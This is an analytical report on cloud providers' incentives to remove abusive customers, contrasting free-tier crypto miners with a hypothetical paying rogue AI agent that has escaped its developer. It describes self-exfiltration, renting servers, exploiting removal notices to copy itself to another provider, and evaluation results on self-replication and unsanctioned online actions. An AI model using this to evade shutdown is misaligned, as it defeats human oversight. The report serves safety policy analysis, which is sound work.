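# Cloud providers' incentives toward abusive customers who pay and those who do not

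## The question and the argument behind it

Cloud providers rent out processors, memory and storage in data centers. They range from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google to small firms with a few racks of graphics chips, and they include build services, which run software developers' code each time it changes. In 2020 and 2021, cryptocurrency miners flooded the free offers of many of these companies. The companies responded firmly, and some ended their free offers altogether. It is unclear whether they would act as firmly against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control and paid full price for its servers. This matters because such a system has to run somewhere, and the company that owns the machine may be the only party able to switch it off quickly.

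### What providers sell, and on what terms

A free tier is a limited amount of computing that a provider gives away in the hope that some users will later pay. At AWS in 2026, a new customer gets $100 of credit on signing up, can earn up to $100 more, and has six months to spend it. When the credit or the time runs out, the customer moves to a paid plan or AWS suspends the account. Build services, which sell continuous integration (CI), also had free tiers. A CI service starts a fresh virtual machine, builds the customer's program on it, runs the tests and shuts the machine down. Because its product is running customers' code, it has to run more or less whatever they submit.

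Paid capacity is mainly either metered or flat-rate. The bill for a metered server is roughly proportional to use, while a flat-rate server or account costs the same each month whether it idles or runs at full load. Sellers of flat-rate capacity count on most customers idling most of the time, so a customer who never idles can lose the provider money even while paying every bill. An engineer at CodeShip, a build service, told The Record for *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* that some miners paid the small account fee, far less than AWS would have charged them directly, and then mined at maximum capacity.

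Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, have their own rental market. According to Contrary Research (2026), the research arm of an investor, the largest clouds and established GPU specialists such as CoreWeave serve most of the demand from AI, but many much smaller firms are now entering, including the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer. It is unclear how many people such firms employ to read abuse complaints. With so many sellers, a customer whom one provider turns away can also try others.

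Every customer accepts a contract that includes an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. AWS (2021) has a short policy that forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of others' rights, promotion of violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems and networks, and spam. The list includes neither cryptocurrency mining nor AI systems that act on their own, though either could fall under one of its headings if it involved fraud or a break-in.

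Customer identification means checking who a customer is before or while serving them. Banks call it "know your customer", or KYC. AWS does only a light check at sign-up. Most new customers can join the free plan without giving a payment method, and when AWS asks for one, it holds one dollar on the card for three to five days to verify the account and prevent fraud. From this hold, the provider learns that the card works, but little about who, or what, is behind the account.

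### Why free processor time attracts miners

Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies depend on proof of work. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) explains that miners create new coins by computing huge numbers of hashes, which other computers on the network verify. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. The miner takes a batch of recent transactions, adds an arbitrary number, computes the hash and checks whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner changes the number and tries again. There is no known shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning the next coins depends on how many guesses its machines make.

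The economics follow from that. Suppose a machine makes *h* guesses a second, the whole network makes *H*, and the network pays out coins worth *R* dollars a day. The machine's expected income is *hR/H* dollars a day, and its profit is

*hR/H − c*

where *c* is what the miner pays per day to run it. Competition among miners keeps *hR/H* close to the running cost of the cheapest hardware and electricity, and a metered cloud server is seldom that cheap, so an honest miner who rents one will usually lose money. On a flat-rate account *c* is fixed, and the miner does best by never letting the processor rest. On a free tier *c* is zero. Any income at all is then profit, however slow the machine.

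Mining cryptocurrency on free build services can earn too little to justify renting servers. *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, a post by the build service LayerCI, describes a code repository that triggered a new run every hour on four other build services. It earned about $77 a month at the April 2021 peak price of WebDollar, a minor coin. A second account made about $2.50 a month from each running copy of its miner. LayerCI estimated that running 60 copies at once would have matched the pay of a full-time job in Vietnam, where the owner appeared to live.

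Mining also needs very little from its host. It has no customers to serve and needs no fixed address, so it can run for a few minutes at a time on machines that then disappear. Drew DeVault, founder of the build service SourceHut, thought this set it apart from older abuse. In *Cryptocurrency is a disaster* (2021), he wrote that before cryptocurrency, a build service had to worry about things like email spam, which it could stop by blocking one network port. Mining let people turn stolen processor time directly into money. The practice began before the wave of 2020, however. *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019) traces the first covert mining to cloud providers' virtual machines, where malicious users exhausted the available capacity.

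A freeloading workload uses capacity for which the provider never receives payment, whether through a free tier, a stolen card or a disputed bill. The standard example is a cryptocurrency miner on a free tier. A paying abusive workload breaks the provider's rules or harms other people while somebody pays its bills in full.

### Why a rogue AI agent would need to rent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. A rogue AI agent is one that acts and obtains resources on its own, outside the control of its developer or any responsible operator. An agent might become rogue by copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's data center, or a person might release it on purpose.

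The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and the most capable models need GPUs that few households own. A rogue agent without its own hardware could break into other people's machines. It could also use a provider's machines without paying, as a freeloading workload much like a miner's, or rent them and pay the bill. The dispute is about the paying customer. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* reproduces the AI safety researcher's rule of thumb for developers, which is that you control a model if it runs on your servers. If it runs on someone else's, you can contact the owners, but they may be "unresponsive or uncooperative".

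In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged long-term autonomous operation not yet feasible and noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for access to cloud computing. In the simplified tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, however, models were strongest at obtaining computing and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto machines and staying there. The best success rate on the 11 self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Both assessments rest largely on models from 2025 or earlier, and in July 2026 agents in one of the institute's own evaluations took unsanctioned action against real targets on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

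### The argument

A participant in *How do you shut down an escaped model*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, asked whether someone who knew that a rogue AI was running on AWS could call the administrators, tell them so and get a reasonable response. One reply was that AWS staff would listen very hard to the complaint that "something is using a bunch of your resources and won't pay", but less hard to the news that a paying customer was running what outsiders considered an escaped AI. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online resources of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses a similar suspicion about AI companies, arguing that companies are reluctant to turn off their own revenue.

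The forum reply is an intuition and cites no cases. But providers have a long record with unwanted customers, and with that record the intuition becomes an argument that can be checked:

1. Providers acted hard against cryptocurrency miners because the miners used capacity and paid nothing.
2. Where miners paid, providers were more lenient.
3. In general, providers tolerate harmful customers who pay until the harm costs the provider something.
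4. A rogue AI agent that paid full price would resemble the paying customer.

Therefore providers would not, unprompted, act as firmly against a paying rogue agent as they did against the miners.

The argument depends heavily on the word "because" in premise 1. Miners on free tiers paid nothing, but they also broke the terms of service and slowed the machines for everyone else, and a provider could have objected to any of these. Premise 2 separates these reasons by keeping the activity the same and changing only the payment. If providers hunted paying miners just as keenly, non-payment was not their reason. Premise 3 keeps the payment and changes the activity, because mining may be a special case. A paying miner harms hardly anyone outside the data center. Premise 4 is a judgment of similarity and is probably the easiest to dispute, since a rogue AI agent might alarm a provider's management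 or its government in a way that no spammer ever has.

Another participant in *How do you shut down an escaped model* objected that Amazon could shut such a system down at its whim, and might well do so over bad publicity or under pressure from Visa and Mastercard. Amazon surely has that power. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a policy paper on rented computing, makes the same point about providers in general. A provider sells access to computing only at a point in time, and can restrict it or shut it off at any stage. A chip that someone has bought and carried away is much harder to recall. The argument above allows for all this, because it concerns what a provider would do "unprompted", before a regulator, a bank or a newspaper gave it a reason.

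The report first covers what a provider gains and loses by removing any customer, then covers the premises one at a time, because each needs its own test.

### Three things that "acting firmly" can mean

A provider can write a ban, look for violators, or cut them off quickly. These cost different amounts, and a provider may do one without the others, but people tend to treat them as the same thing when they call a company tough or lax.

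Writing a ban costs a cloud provider only some lawyers' time, and the cost is about the same whether or not the banned customers pay. AWS could add rogue AI agents to its acceptable use policy, but the change would not by itself remove any of them from its servers.

Looking for violators takes continuous work by engineers, as well as monitoring tools. AWS reserves the right in its policy to investigate suspected violations but does not promise to search for them. A provider has its own motive to search for freeloading workloads, which show up in its accounts as machines at full load with no revenue, but a paying abusive workload looks like a good customer there. The law review article *Compute Monitoring* discusses two of the limits on what a provider can see: technical safeguards such as encryption and confidential computing, which keep a customer's data unreadable to the provider, and policies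 that restrict the provider's own access to that data.

Termination means cutting a customer off against the customer's will. A provider that terminates a paying customer loses that customer's future payments. Even a provider willing to do this may act slowly. Under AWS's contract terms, when AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content violates the law or the agreement, it notifies the customer and may ask the customer to remove the content or disable access to it. This notice is a sensible courtesy to a business with one infected web page, but a rogue AI agent could use the warning as a chance to copy itself to another provider.

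## When it pays a provider to remove a customer

A provider that discovers an abusive customer can keep the customer or terminate the service, and either choice has a downside. This section first assumes that the provider cares only about money. Real companies also care about other things, but money alone explains much of why a provider's incentives differ between a cryptocurrency miner on a free tier and an abusive customer who pays.

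### The decision rule

Take one customer on one server and count everything in dollars per hour:

- *p* is the price the provider actually receives. For a freeloading workload it is zero.
- *c* is the avoidable cost, which the provider would save by not running the workload.
- *L* is the expected harm borne by the provider, such as fines, refunds, blocked addresses and lost business, with each loss multiplied by its probability.
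- *q* is the chance that the provider resells the freed capacity at once.
- *m* is the margin on that resale.
- *E* is the cost of finding, checking and removing the customer, including the cost of sometimes removing an honest customer by mistake.

Keeping the customer yields *p − c − L*. Removing the customer yields *qm − E*. Removal therefore pays when

*L + qm > (p − c) + E*

The left side is the harm the provider avoids by removing the customer and the income it gets from the next tenant. The right side is the margin it gives up plus the cost of the removal.

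*c* excludes the purchase price of the chips, because the provider has already spent that money and does not get it back by switching a customer off. The avoidable cost of a GPU server is therefore small compared with its rent. *E* is a one-off cost, which the provider has to spread over the hours the customer would otherwise have stayed. A $500 review of a customer who would have stayed for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) costs $0.50 an hour. If the customer would have left after ten hours, the same review costs $50 an hour, so it is often cheaper to ignore brief abuse.

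If the next tenant pays the same price, *m* equals *p − c*, and the rule becomes simpler. Removal then pays once the harm borne by the provider exceeds

*(1 − q)(p − c) + E*

### A paying customer on a GPU server

Nebius, a GPU cloud company, raised its hourly price for Nvidia's H100 chip from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, a server with eight H100s earns $36 an hour. The other numbers here are illustrative. The server costs $4 an hour to run, and the provider spreads the $500 cost of a review over 1,000 hours.

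When the provider has idle capacity, *q* is zero, and it loses the whole $32 margin by removing the customer. Removal then pays only if the customer causes the provider more than $32.50 of harm an hour. When capacity is sold out, *q* is one and *m* is $32, because another customer immediately takes the server at the same price. Removal then pays if the harm exceeds $0.50 an hour.

The $4 is a guess, but the result does not depend much on it. A server that draws ten kilowatts uses a dollar's worth of electricity an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, which leaves $3 for cooling, wear and support. A whole company's accounts can give an upper limit on avoidable cost. In the second quarter of 2026, Nebius had revenue of $582.3 million and adjusted earnings of $236.2 million before interest, taxes and depreciation, so it kept about 41 cents of each dollar after running costs. Those costs include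 salaries and offices, which Nebius would still pay for after removing one customer. Even if all of them were avoidable, the margin on the server would be about $14.60, and removal from an idle data center would be profitable only above roughly $15 an hour.

Prices matter more because they vary so much between providers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a consultancy's index, puts the cheapest H100s in July 2026 at $1.38 an hour, on marketplaces and small clouds, while Google Cloud listed a server with eight of them at $88.49 an hour, or about $11 per GPU. S&P Global Energy, which launched daily price assessments for rented GPUs in December 2026, attributes such differences to chip generation, provider, type of service and contract structure. The table shows the harm per hour above which removing a customer pays, assuming the same illustrative costs as before and a next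 tenant who pays the same price.

| Server with eight GPUs | Price per hour | Idle capacity (*q* = 0) | Even odds of resale (*q* = 0.5) | Sold out (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, cheapest hosts, July 2026 | $11.04 | $7.54 | $4.02 | $0.50 |
| H100, Nebius, October 2026 | $36.00 | $32.50 | $16.50 | $0.50 |
| B200 (a newer chip), Nebius, October 2026 | $68.00 | $64.50 | $32.50 | $0.50 |
| H100, Google Cloud, July 2026 | $88.49 | $84.99 | $42.75 | $0.50 |

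The table does not rank these companies by leniency, because *L* also differs between them. A large, well-known cloud provider with many corporate customers probably loses more from the same scandal than a small host does.

On small servers without GPUs, a review can cost more than the server earns. At Nebius' October prices for ordinary processors and memory, a server with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory earns about 13 cents an hour. A $500 review spread over 1,000 hours costs 50 cents an hour, nearly four times as much. The provider would lose almost no income by removing such a customer, but it also can't afford a human review. It will probably either leave the customer alone or use software to decide the case.

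### Why providers wait for complaints

Finding an abusive customer costs $500 only if the provider already knows whom to review. If one paying customer in 1,000 is abusive and the provider reviews everybody, it spends $500,000 for each abusive customer it finds. Over a stay of 1,000 hours, that is $500 an hour, far more than any server in the table earns. If the provider reviews only customers who have drawn complaints, and half of the complaints are right, the cost falls to $1,000 per abusive customer, or $1 an hour. A provider that follows the rule will therefore answer complaints about its paying customers but seldom look for abuse on its own.

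Mistaken removals can cost a provider more than reviews do. If one removal in ten hits an honest customer who would have stayed for 1,000 hours on the $36 server, a provider with idle capacity loses $32,000 of margin. Spread over the nine correct removals, that is about $3,600 each, or $3.60 an hour, seven times the cost of the review. The provider can make fewer mistakes by checking more carefully, but this raises the cost of reviews. When it mistakenly removes an honest user from a free tier, it loses only the chance that the user would have paid later. A provider is therefore more willing to remove abusive users who don't pay, because it has no income to lose from them and its mistakes cost it less.

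*L* is an average over everything that might happen, so even a small chance of a large loss can make removal worthwhile. Over 1,000 hours, the paying customer on the $36 server is worth $32,500 to a provider with idle capacity, including the cost of the review the provider avoids. If the customer might cost the provider $10 million, removal pays once the probability of that loss exceeds about one in 300. For this to motivate the provider, someone there has to think of the possibility and take it seriously, and the provider itself has to bear the loss.

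### Whether GPU capacity is scarce

Because of the resale term *qm*, how a provider treats a paying customer depends on how full the data center is. If every machine is busy and customers are waiting, the provider can remove someone and immediately earn money from the freed machine. Removing a customer brings in nothing when a suitable machine is already idle, because the next customer can use that one.

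GPUs were scarce for most of 2026. Toward the end of 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that she spent a lot of her time looking for last-minute capacity. The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists on-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, as sold out in February, March and April 2026. For a provider in that market, *q* was close to one, so it could give up an abusive customer who paid in full nearly as easily as one who did not.

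GPU rents kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites calculations by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

The market turned in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden overhang of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, gives several of its figures:

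- An executive at a company that runs AI models for others said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks.
- The hourly on-demand price of a B200 fell by 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24, according to the data firm Ornn, although prices then recovered slightly.
- At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of those present wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

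Some of the new sellers were also customers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said AI startups may have committed to more servers than they could use. Large providers also had unused capacity. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* relays a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also looking for new customers for about 50,000 H200s after Anthropic declined to renew its lease.

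This evidence is patchy. The steepest fall was reported by one unnamed executive, and most GPU capacity is sold under private contracts with unpublished prices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought the world was badly short of computing infrastructure. The B200's price fell 8.8 percent after rising 120 percent, which left it at about twice its January level. GPU rental in December 2026 was probably expensive but no longer reliably sold out. This favors an abusive customer who pays, because a high *p* and a low *q* both raise the amount of harm a provider will tolerate. The same customer would probably have faced a higher risk of removal in April.

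When prices change, the next customer may pay more or less than the present one. Suppose a customer fixed the price of an H200 in January, and by autumn the provider could charge 160 percent more. If other customers were waiting, the provider would gain by removing this one even if *L* were zero. It can't simply evict a customer who keeps to the contract, but a breach of the acceptable use policy gives it grounds to do so. When prices fall, the incentive reverses. A provider that removes a customer paying $15 an hour per GPU, when nobody else will pay more than $10 to $12, loses $24 to $40 an hour on an eight-GPU server even if it replaces the customer at once.

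Providers can also sell spare machines on interruptible terms, charging less but keeping the right to take the machine back when a better customer appears. *q* is then rarely zero, but *m* is low. If the $36 server could earn $12 an hour this way, *m* would be $8, and removing the customer would pay once the harm exceeded $24.50 an hour instead of $32.50.

### Free accounts

Suppose somebody rents the same eight-GPU server with a stolen card and the provider never gets its money, so *p* is zero. Keeping this customer loses $4 an hour, while removal costs $0.50, so the provider gains by removing them even if capacity is idle and they do no other harm. If a paying customer did the same thing on the same server, the provider would gain by removing them only if the harm exceeded $32.50 an hour. The two cases differ by $36, the price of the server. The rule predicts premises 1 and 2 of the argument,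 that providers acted against miners because the miners did not pay and were more lenient when they did, but it does not show that providers actually behaved that way.

Most free accounts cost the provider far less than a GPU server does. If an account would cost $2 in total before its allowance runs out, and an employee spends $5 worth of time reviewing it, the provider loses at least $3, even when the account belongs to a miner and the employee closes it in its first minute. Reviewing 100,000 such accounts would cost $500,000, compared with $200,000 for ignoring them. Much of that $500,000 would be wasted, because the owner of a closed account can open another within minutes.

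A change to the sign-up rules affects all accounts at once, including future ones. If asking every new user for a payment card costs the provider $100,000 in engineering time and lost sign-ups, that is $1 for each of the 100,000 accounts, and the provider saves money if the rule keeps out more than half of them. This explains why providers changed who could have a free account instead of policing accounts one by one. It also means a provider can be strict with free users as a group while giving very little attention to any one of them.

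Software similarly lowers *E*, since a program that detects mining costs about the same whether it examines a thousand accounts or a million. The $2 also leaves out the cost of delays when machines are full. A miner on a busy build service delays paying customers' jobs, which annoys them and loses the provider some margin. If these costs are high enough, even the $5 review would pay for itself.

### Harm to everyone else

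The rule does not include harm to outsiders. Suppose the customer on the $36 server attacks other people's computers and does $1,000 of damage an hour, while the provider spends $5 an hour answering complaints. If the provider has idle machines, it keeps this customer, because $5 is less than $32.50. If it is sold out, it removes the customer, because $5 is more than $0.50. The damage to victims is the same in both cases, and the provider removes the attacker in the second only because someone else wants the server.

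Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. There is also an older legal literature on what to do when one company could stop another party's wrongdoing but has no reason to. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) studied third parties who can prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant does by refusing to certify false accounts. He argued that it makes sense to impose duties on these gatekeepers only if ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeepers lack sufficient incentives of their own. The gatekeepers must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have, and the law must be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

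Under the decision rule, a provider's own incentives are insufficient when *L* is small and its machines are not full. Kraakman's condition about alternatives is harder to meet. Terminating a customer prevents little if another provider rents them a server the same day, which is easy in a market with many more sellers than buyers. This weakens the case for acting alone, even for a provider that cares about the victims, since it would lose the income while the harm continued from another provider's servers.

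Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers who act as bouncers, keeping wrongdoers out, from those who act as chaperones, monitoring a continuing relationship. A cloud provider acts as a bouncer when it checks customers at sign-up and as a chaperone when it monitors customers who already have servers. The figures for free accounts show why providers prefer sign-up checks when customers are numerous and each is worth little. However, a customer with a valid card and a plausible story passes those checks, and after that only monitoring could reveal anything wrong.

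Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner (2006) applied this kind of reasoning to the internet in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, arguing that internet service providers should bear some liability when their subscribers create or spread malicious code. The people who write such code are often anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. The service provider is easy to find and well placed to detect or interrupt the attack. In terms of the rule, liability adds part of the external harm to *L*.

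The usual objection to liability is that it would make providers too quick to cut customers off. The objection has some merit, because the rule leaves out the customer's interests as well as the victims'. An honest business may lose far more from a sudden shutdown than the provider earned from that customer. When capacity is sold out, the provider in the table gains by removing anyone whose expected harm exceeds $0.50 an hour, and a doubtful complaint might be enough to push a customer past that threshold. If liability raised *L* by the full amount of every alleged harm, providers could treat innocent customers much worse, especially if checking allegations is expensive.

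Some of the harm that customers do to outsiders also hurts the provider, even when no law holds it responsible. Michel van Eeten and Johannes Bauer (2008) interviewed people at internet service providers, software vendors and other companies for the OECD working paper *Economics of Malware*, and found that service providers had mixed incentives. Security measures cost money, but so do infected customers, who call the help desk and cause other networks to complain. Blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses known to send spam or attacks, were a particularly strong incentive. Networks that use them refuse traffic from those addresses. If a provider ignores complaints for too long, its innocent customers' addresses may be listed too, and those customers then can't send mail.

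A blocklist can thus make it profitable for a provider to remove a customer it would otherwise have kept. Suppose one abusive customer gets a run of 256 addresses blocked, and 50 other customers, each worth $1 an hour in margin, leave as a result. *L* rises to $50 an hour, which is above the $32.50 threshold. But this works only for harm that outsiders can see and trace to an address. Spam is easy to trace, but a customer who plans a fraud on a server and commits it from somewhere else may never appear on a blocklist.

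### Where the rule falls short

The rule treats a provider as one decision-maker who knows all six quantities, but in practice different people know different ones. A salesperson who earns commission on revenue gains from *p* and may never hear about *L*. An abuse team handles complaints about customers but usually brings in no income, so its managers may judge it by how many cases it closes and how little it costs. A large account with its own sales representative will probably get more patience than the rule implies, and a small one less. An overworked abuse team may also leave a case unread for weeks, even though removal would pay, because nobody has estimated what the delay costs.

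Providers also remove customers for reasons that have little to do with profit. A law may require it, employees may object to working for a client they find repugnant, or the owners may have convictions of their own. SourceHut's founder titled his complaint about miners *Cryptocurrency is a disaster*, which suggests he objected to more than the cost of his servers. Small firms like his can act on such views quickly because the person who holds them also controls the machines.

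*L* is more useful if it includes only money. If it also included a dollar value for each of these motives, the rule would fit any decision after the fact. With *L* restricted to money, a provider's decision to terminate a paying customer at a clear financial loss is evidence that the law, its staff or its values made the difference.

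## Miners who paid nothing

By the decision rule, a provider gains by removing a miner who pays nothing, even if the miner does no other harm. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that non-payment was the providers' actual reason. The evidence is mainly what providers wrote when they restricted their free offers and which remedies they chose.

### The reasons providers gave

Most of the restrictions came within about a year. GitLab, a code-hosting company, announced limits on its free build service in September 2020, according to LayerCI. On November 2, the build service Travis CI replaced its free builds for public projects with a trial of about 1,000 minutes. Microsoft stopped giving open-source projects free grants on its build service in February 2021, according to The Record. SourceHut began charging new users for builds on May 1, and GitLab began asking new free users for a payment card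 on May 17. Docker, which sells tools for packaging software, ended free automatic builds in June. Slashdot's *Cryptocurrency Miners Force Changes to Free Tiers at Docker* quotes a Docker manager who blamed "a massive growth in the number of bad actors".

GitLab (2021) said it asked for cards because the abuse raised its costs, caused intermittent performance problems, and forced its teams to work around the clock. GitLab's *The shared_runner_queues SLI of the ci-runners service* (2021), an incident record from March 3, describes about eight hours in which some jobs waited longer than normal because of abuse. GitLab's director of engineering, Wayne Haber, told The Daily Swig that the abuse rose and fell with the value of cryptocurrencies.

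Travis CI, in *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), blamed miners and operators of Tor nodes (relays that hide where internet traffic comes from) for tying up its build queues and slowing the service "for everyone". Tor nodes don't produce coins, so the company was complaining about its machines being occupied, regardless of what ran on them.

According to SourceHut's *builds.sr.ht migration*, builds were its most expensive service, and even before miners arrived it often had to contact non-paying users who submitted too many resource-intensive jobs. Miners then filled the queue, other users waited, and administrators lost time they wanted to spend on development. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) recalled periods of near-complete outage. In 2021, he estimated that the whole industry had lost thousands of hours of engineering time.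 He expected the payment rule to affect about half of SourceHut's build users.

The Record reported that SourceHut and Travis CI were ending their free offers in order to protect paying customers, whose service was getting worse. But SourceHut's announcement referred to "normal users" and Travis CI's to "everyone", and both groups included people who paid nothing. LayerCI objected that miners broke its terms of service and did not mention paying customers. The Record's interpretation is plausible, because these companies depend on revenue from paying customers, but it goes beyond the reasons they gave.

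Freedesktop.org gives open-source projects free infrastructure, including build machines. In March 2023, attackers who had tried to mine there the previous summer returned and compromised all of those machines. In *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only*, the administrators called the attempts a "breach in the trust" they gave users and limited the machines to known, official projects. They acted about as firmly as the commercial services, although they had no paying customers to protect.

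### Remedies as evidence of motive

AWS's older free tier terms forbid mining under any free offer. They date from August 2018, and AWS (2025) still publishes them for customers with 12-month offers. If a customer mines anyway, AWS may charge its standard rates for the computing and may also suspend the customer's access to some or all services. Charging standard rates makes the miner a paying customer, assuming the card works. This comes close to offering miners a way to pay, which providers would have no reason to do if they objected only to mining itself. Suspension protects AWS if the card fails, but it also lets AWS remove a miner it doesn't want, so the clause is consistent with objecting either to mining itself or to not being paid for it.

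AWS's July 2025 terms for newer customers contain no mining clause, but they let AWS charge standard rates to anyone who turns out to be ineligible for a free offer.

Bans on mining with free accounts predate the 2020 wave. *GCPのFree Trialでは暗号通貨の採掘が禁止されている* (2017), a post on the Japanese programming site Qiita, quotes one from Google's free-trial terms. The post's author found the ban unsurprising but thought it odd that Google named mining, since there are many other ways to waste a free processor, and guessed that too many users were mining for Google to ignore it.

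Terms against avoiding fees in general are older still. AWS (2012) forbade use "intended to avoid incurring fees" in a contract for US federal agencies. Google added similar wording to its terms in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares successive versions of companies' contracts. Google could already bill a customer more often, or require the customer to buy credits in advance, if it saw a risk of non-payment, bad faith or dishonesty. The new version adds attempts to avoid fees to that list. It also lets Google suspend customers who use a slow payment method, such as a bank transfer, if they seem unlikely to pay.

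ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026), a summary of the same change, emphasizes a power to charge a dishonest customer for a full month. That power is in section 2.1(b) of the contract, which Google Cloud identifies in its change log as the billing options for Workspace, its office software. It therefore does not apply to rented servers. The September wording comes from ConductAtlas' copy and is newer than the log, and ConductAtlas recorded another revision in October. If the copy is accurate, Google first responds to a customer who avoids fees by collecting the money sooner.

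GitLab's card requirement, by contrast, brought in no money, because GitLab placed a one-dollar authorization on the card and never collected it. The requirement gave GitLab some evidence of who the user was and made each additional account harder to open, and it was cheaper than reviewing accounts one by one. In January 2022, GitLab dropped the requirement for newer users whose jobs ran under a group or account with unused purchased minutes, which shows it was willing to accept payment in place of identification. The difference between the two may be smaller than it looks, since whoever bought the minutes had presumably already given GitLab some payment details.

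SourceHut's remedy was even less about revenue. Anyone who couldn't afford the fee could email an explanation and get free service, "no questions asked". The founder reports in *What's cooking on SourceHut?* (DeVault, 2021) that he accepted four pictures and three videos of penguins as payment from a user in the Falkland Islands who had trouble with the card processor. SourceHut was evidently willing to serve people for free, but not to let strangers take large amounts of computing under dozens of accounts. To get free service, a miner would have had to write a separate plausible email for each account.

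### When an invoice exists but the money does not stay

Mining paid for with a stolen card is still a freeloading workload. The provider sends an invoice and receives the money, but when the cardholder notices and disputes the charge, the bank takes the money back from the provider, usually with a fee. This is called a chargeback.

A hijacked account is less clear-cut, because its real owner has a working card. The provider unknowingly bills the victim for whatever the hijacker uses, as Weiss (2023) explains in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*. In December 2021, AWS customer Jonny Platt received a bill for $45,000 after someone mined the cryptocurrency Monero on his account for several weeks. The hijacker made $800, according to Tom's Hardware's *$45,000 AWS Crypto-Mining Hack Generates $800 of Monero*, so each dollar of coins used about $56 of computing.

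Platt complained that support had still not replied 23 hours after he contacted it. According to Digital Trends, he also pointed out that the mining script was a plain text file, which AWS could have found by scanning for well-known lines of code. The mining went on for weeks in an account that appeared to be paying, while GitLab's teams were working around the clock against miners on free accounts. This is only one case, though, and AWS may have had good reasons not to scan customers' files.

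Under AWS's customer agreement, as ConductAtlas summarizes it, customers bear this loss because they are responsible for all activity under their accounts, including activity by unauthorized outsiders, unless AWS's own breach caused it. In practice, AWS forgives at least some of these bills. Last Week in AWS's *An AWS Free Tier Bill Shock* advises victims to wait until AWS has reversed the charges before closing the account. The University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* includes a procedure for seeking refunds from AWS after cost overruns. The share of victims who get their money back is unclear.

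That share matters for the provider's incentive. Suppose a provider eventually collects a fraction *r* of the bills from hijacked accounts and forgives the rest. The expected price is then *rp*, and its expected margin is

*rp − c*

On the illustrative GPU server from the previous section, which earns $36 an hour and costs $4 to run, this is positive whenever *r* is above one-ninth. A provider with idle machines that forgave half of these bills would still make $14 an hour on average, before counting support costs and the loss of angry customers. It has much less reason to look for hijackers than for users of stolen cards, from whom it collects almost nothing.

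### Google's offer to pay for undetected mining

Google has accepted part of the loss from hijacked accounts. In June 2023, Smith and Peacock (2023) announced in *New Cryptomining Protection Program offers $1 million for costly cryptomining attacks* that Google would cover up to $1 million of a customer's unauthorized mining costs. They wrote that a single attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days, and cited a Google report that 65% of compromised cloud accounts had been used for mining. They called the offer an example of "shared fate", meaning that Google loses money too if its security tools fail.

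The conditions in Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* narrow this considerably:

- The customer must have the Premium or Enterprise tier of Google's security product and follow its list of precautions.
- Only mining on Linux virtual machines in Google's main server-rental service counts. Windows machines, several other services and machines with encrypted memory are excluded.
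- The customer must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, supply evidence, and help Google's engineers investigate.
- Google pays in credits, which have no cash value and expire after 12 months, up to $1 million per customer in any 12 months.
- Google pays nothing for costs that arise after it has warned the customer.
- Customers who do the mining themselves get nothing, since running mining software breaks Google's terms.

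Most of the risk therefore stays with customers. Google compensates them only when its detector misses an attack. Most of the income it then gives up would not have existed without the hijacker, so its real loss is the extra cost of running the hijacker's computing.

When the detector does work, Google promises only to notify the customer, who is then responsible for stopping the miner and paying any further charges. Google has a reasonable justification, since shutting down a customer's machines might break a legitimate business. Still, the program leaves a confirmed miner running at the victim's expense until the victim acts, which is much gentler treatment than free-tier miners got.

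### How much of the premise survives

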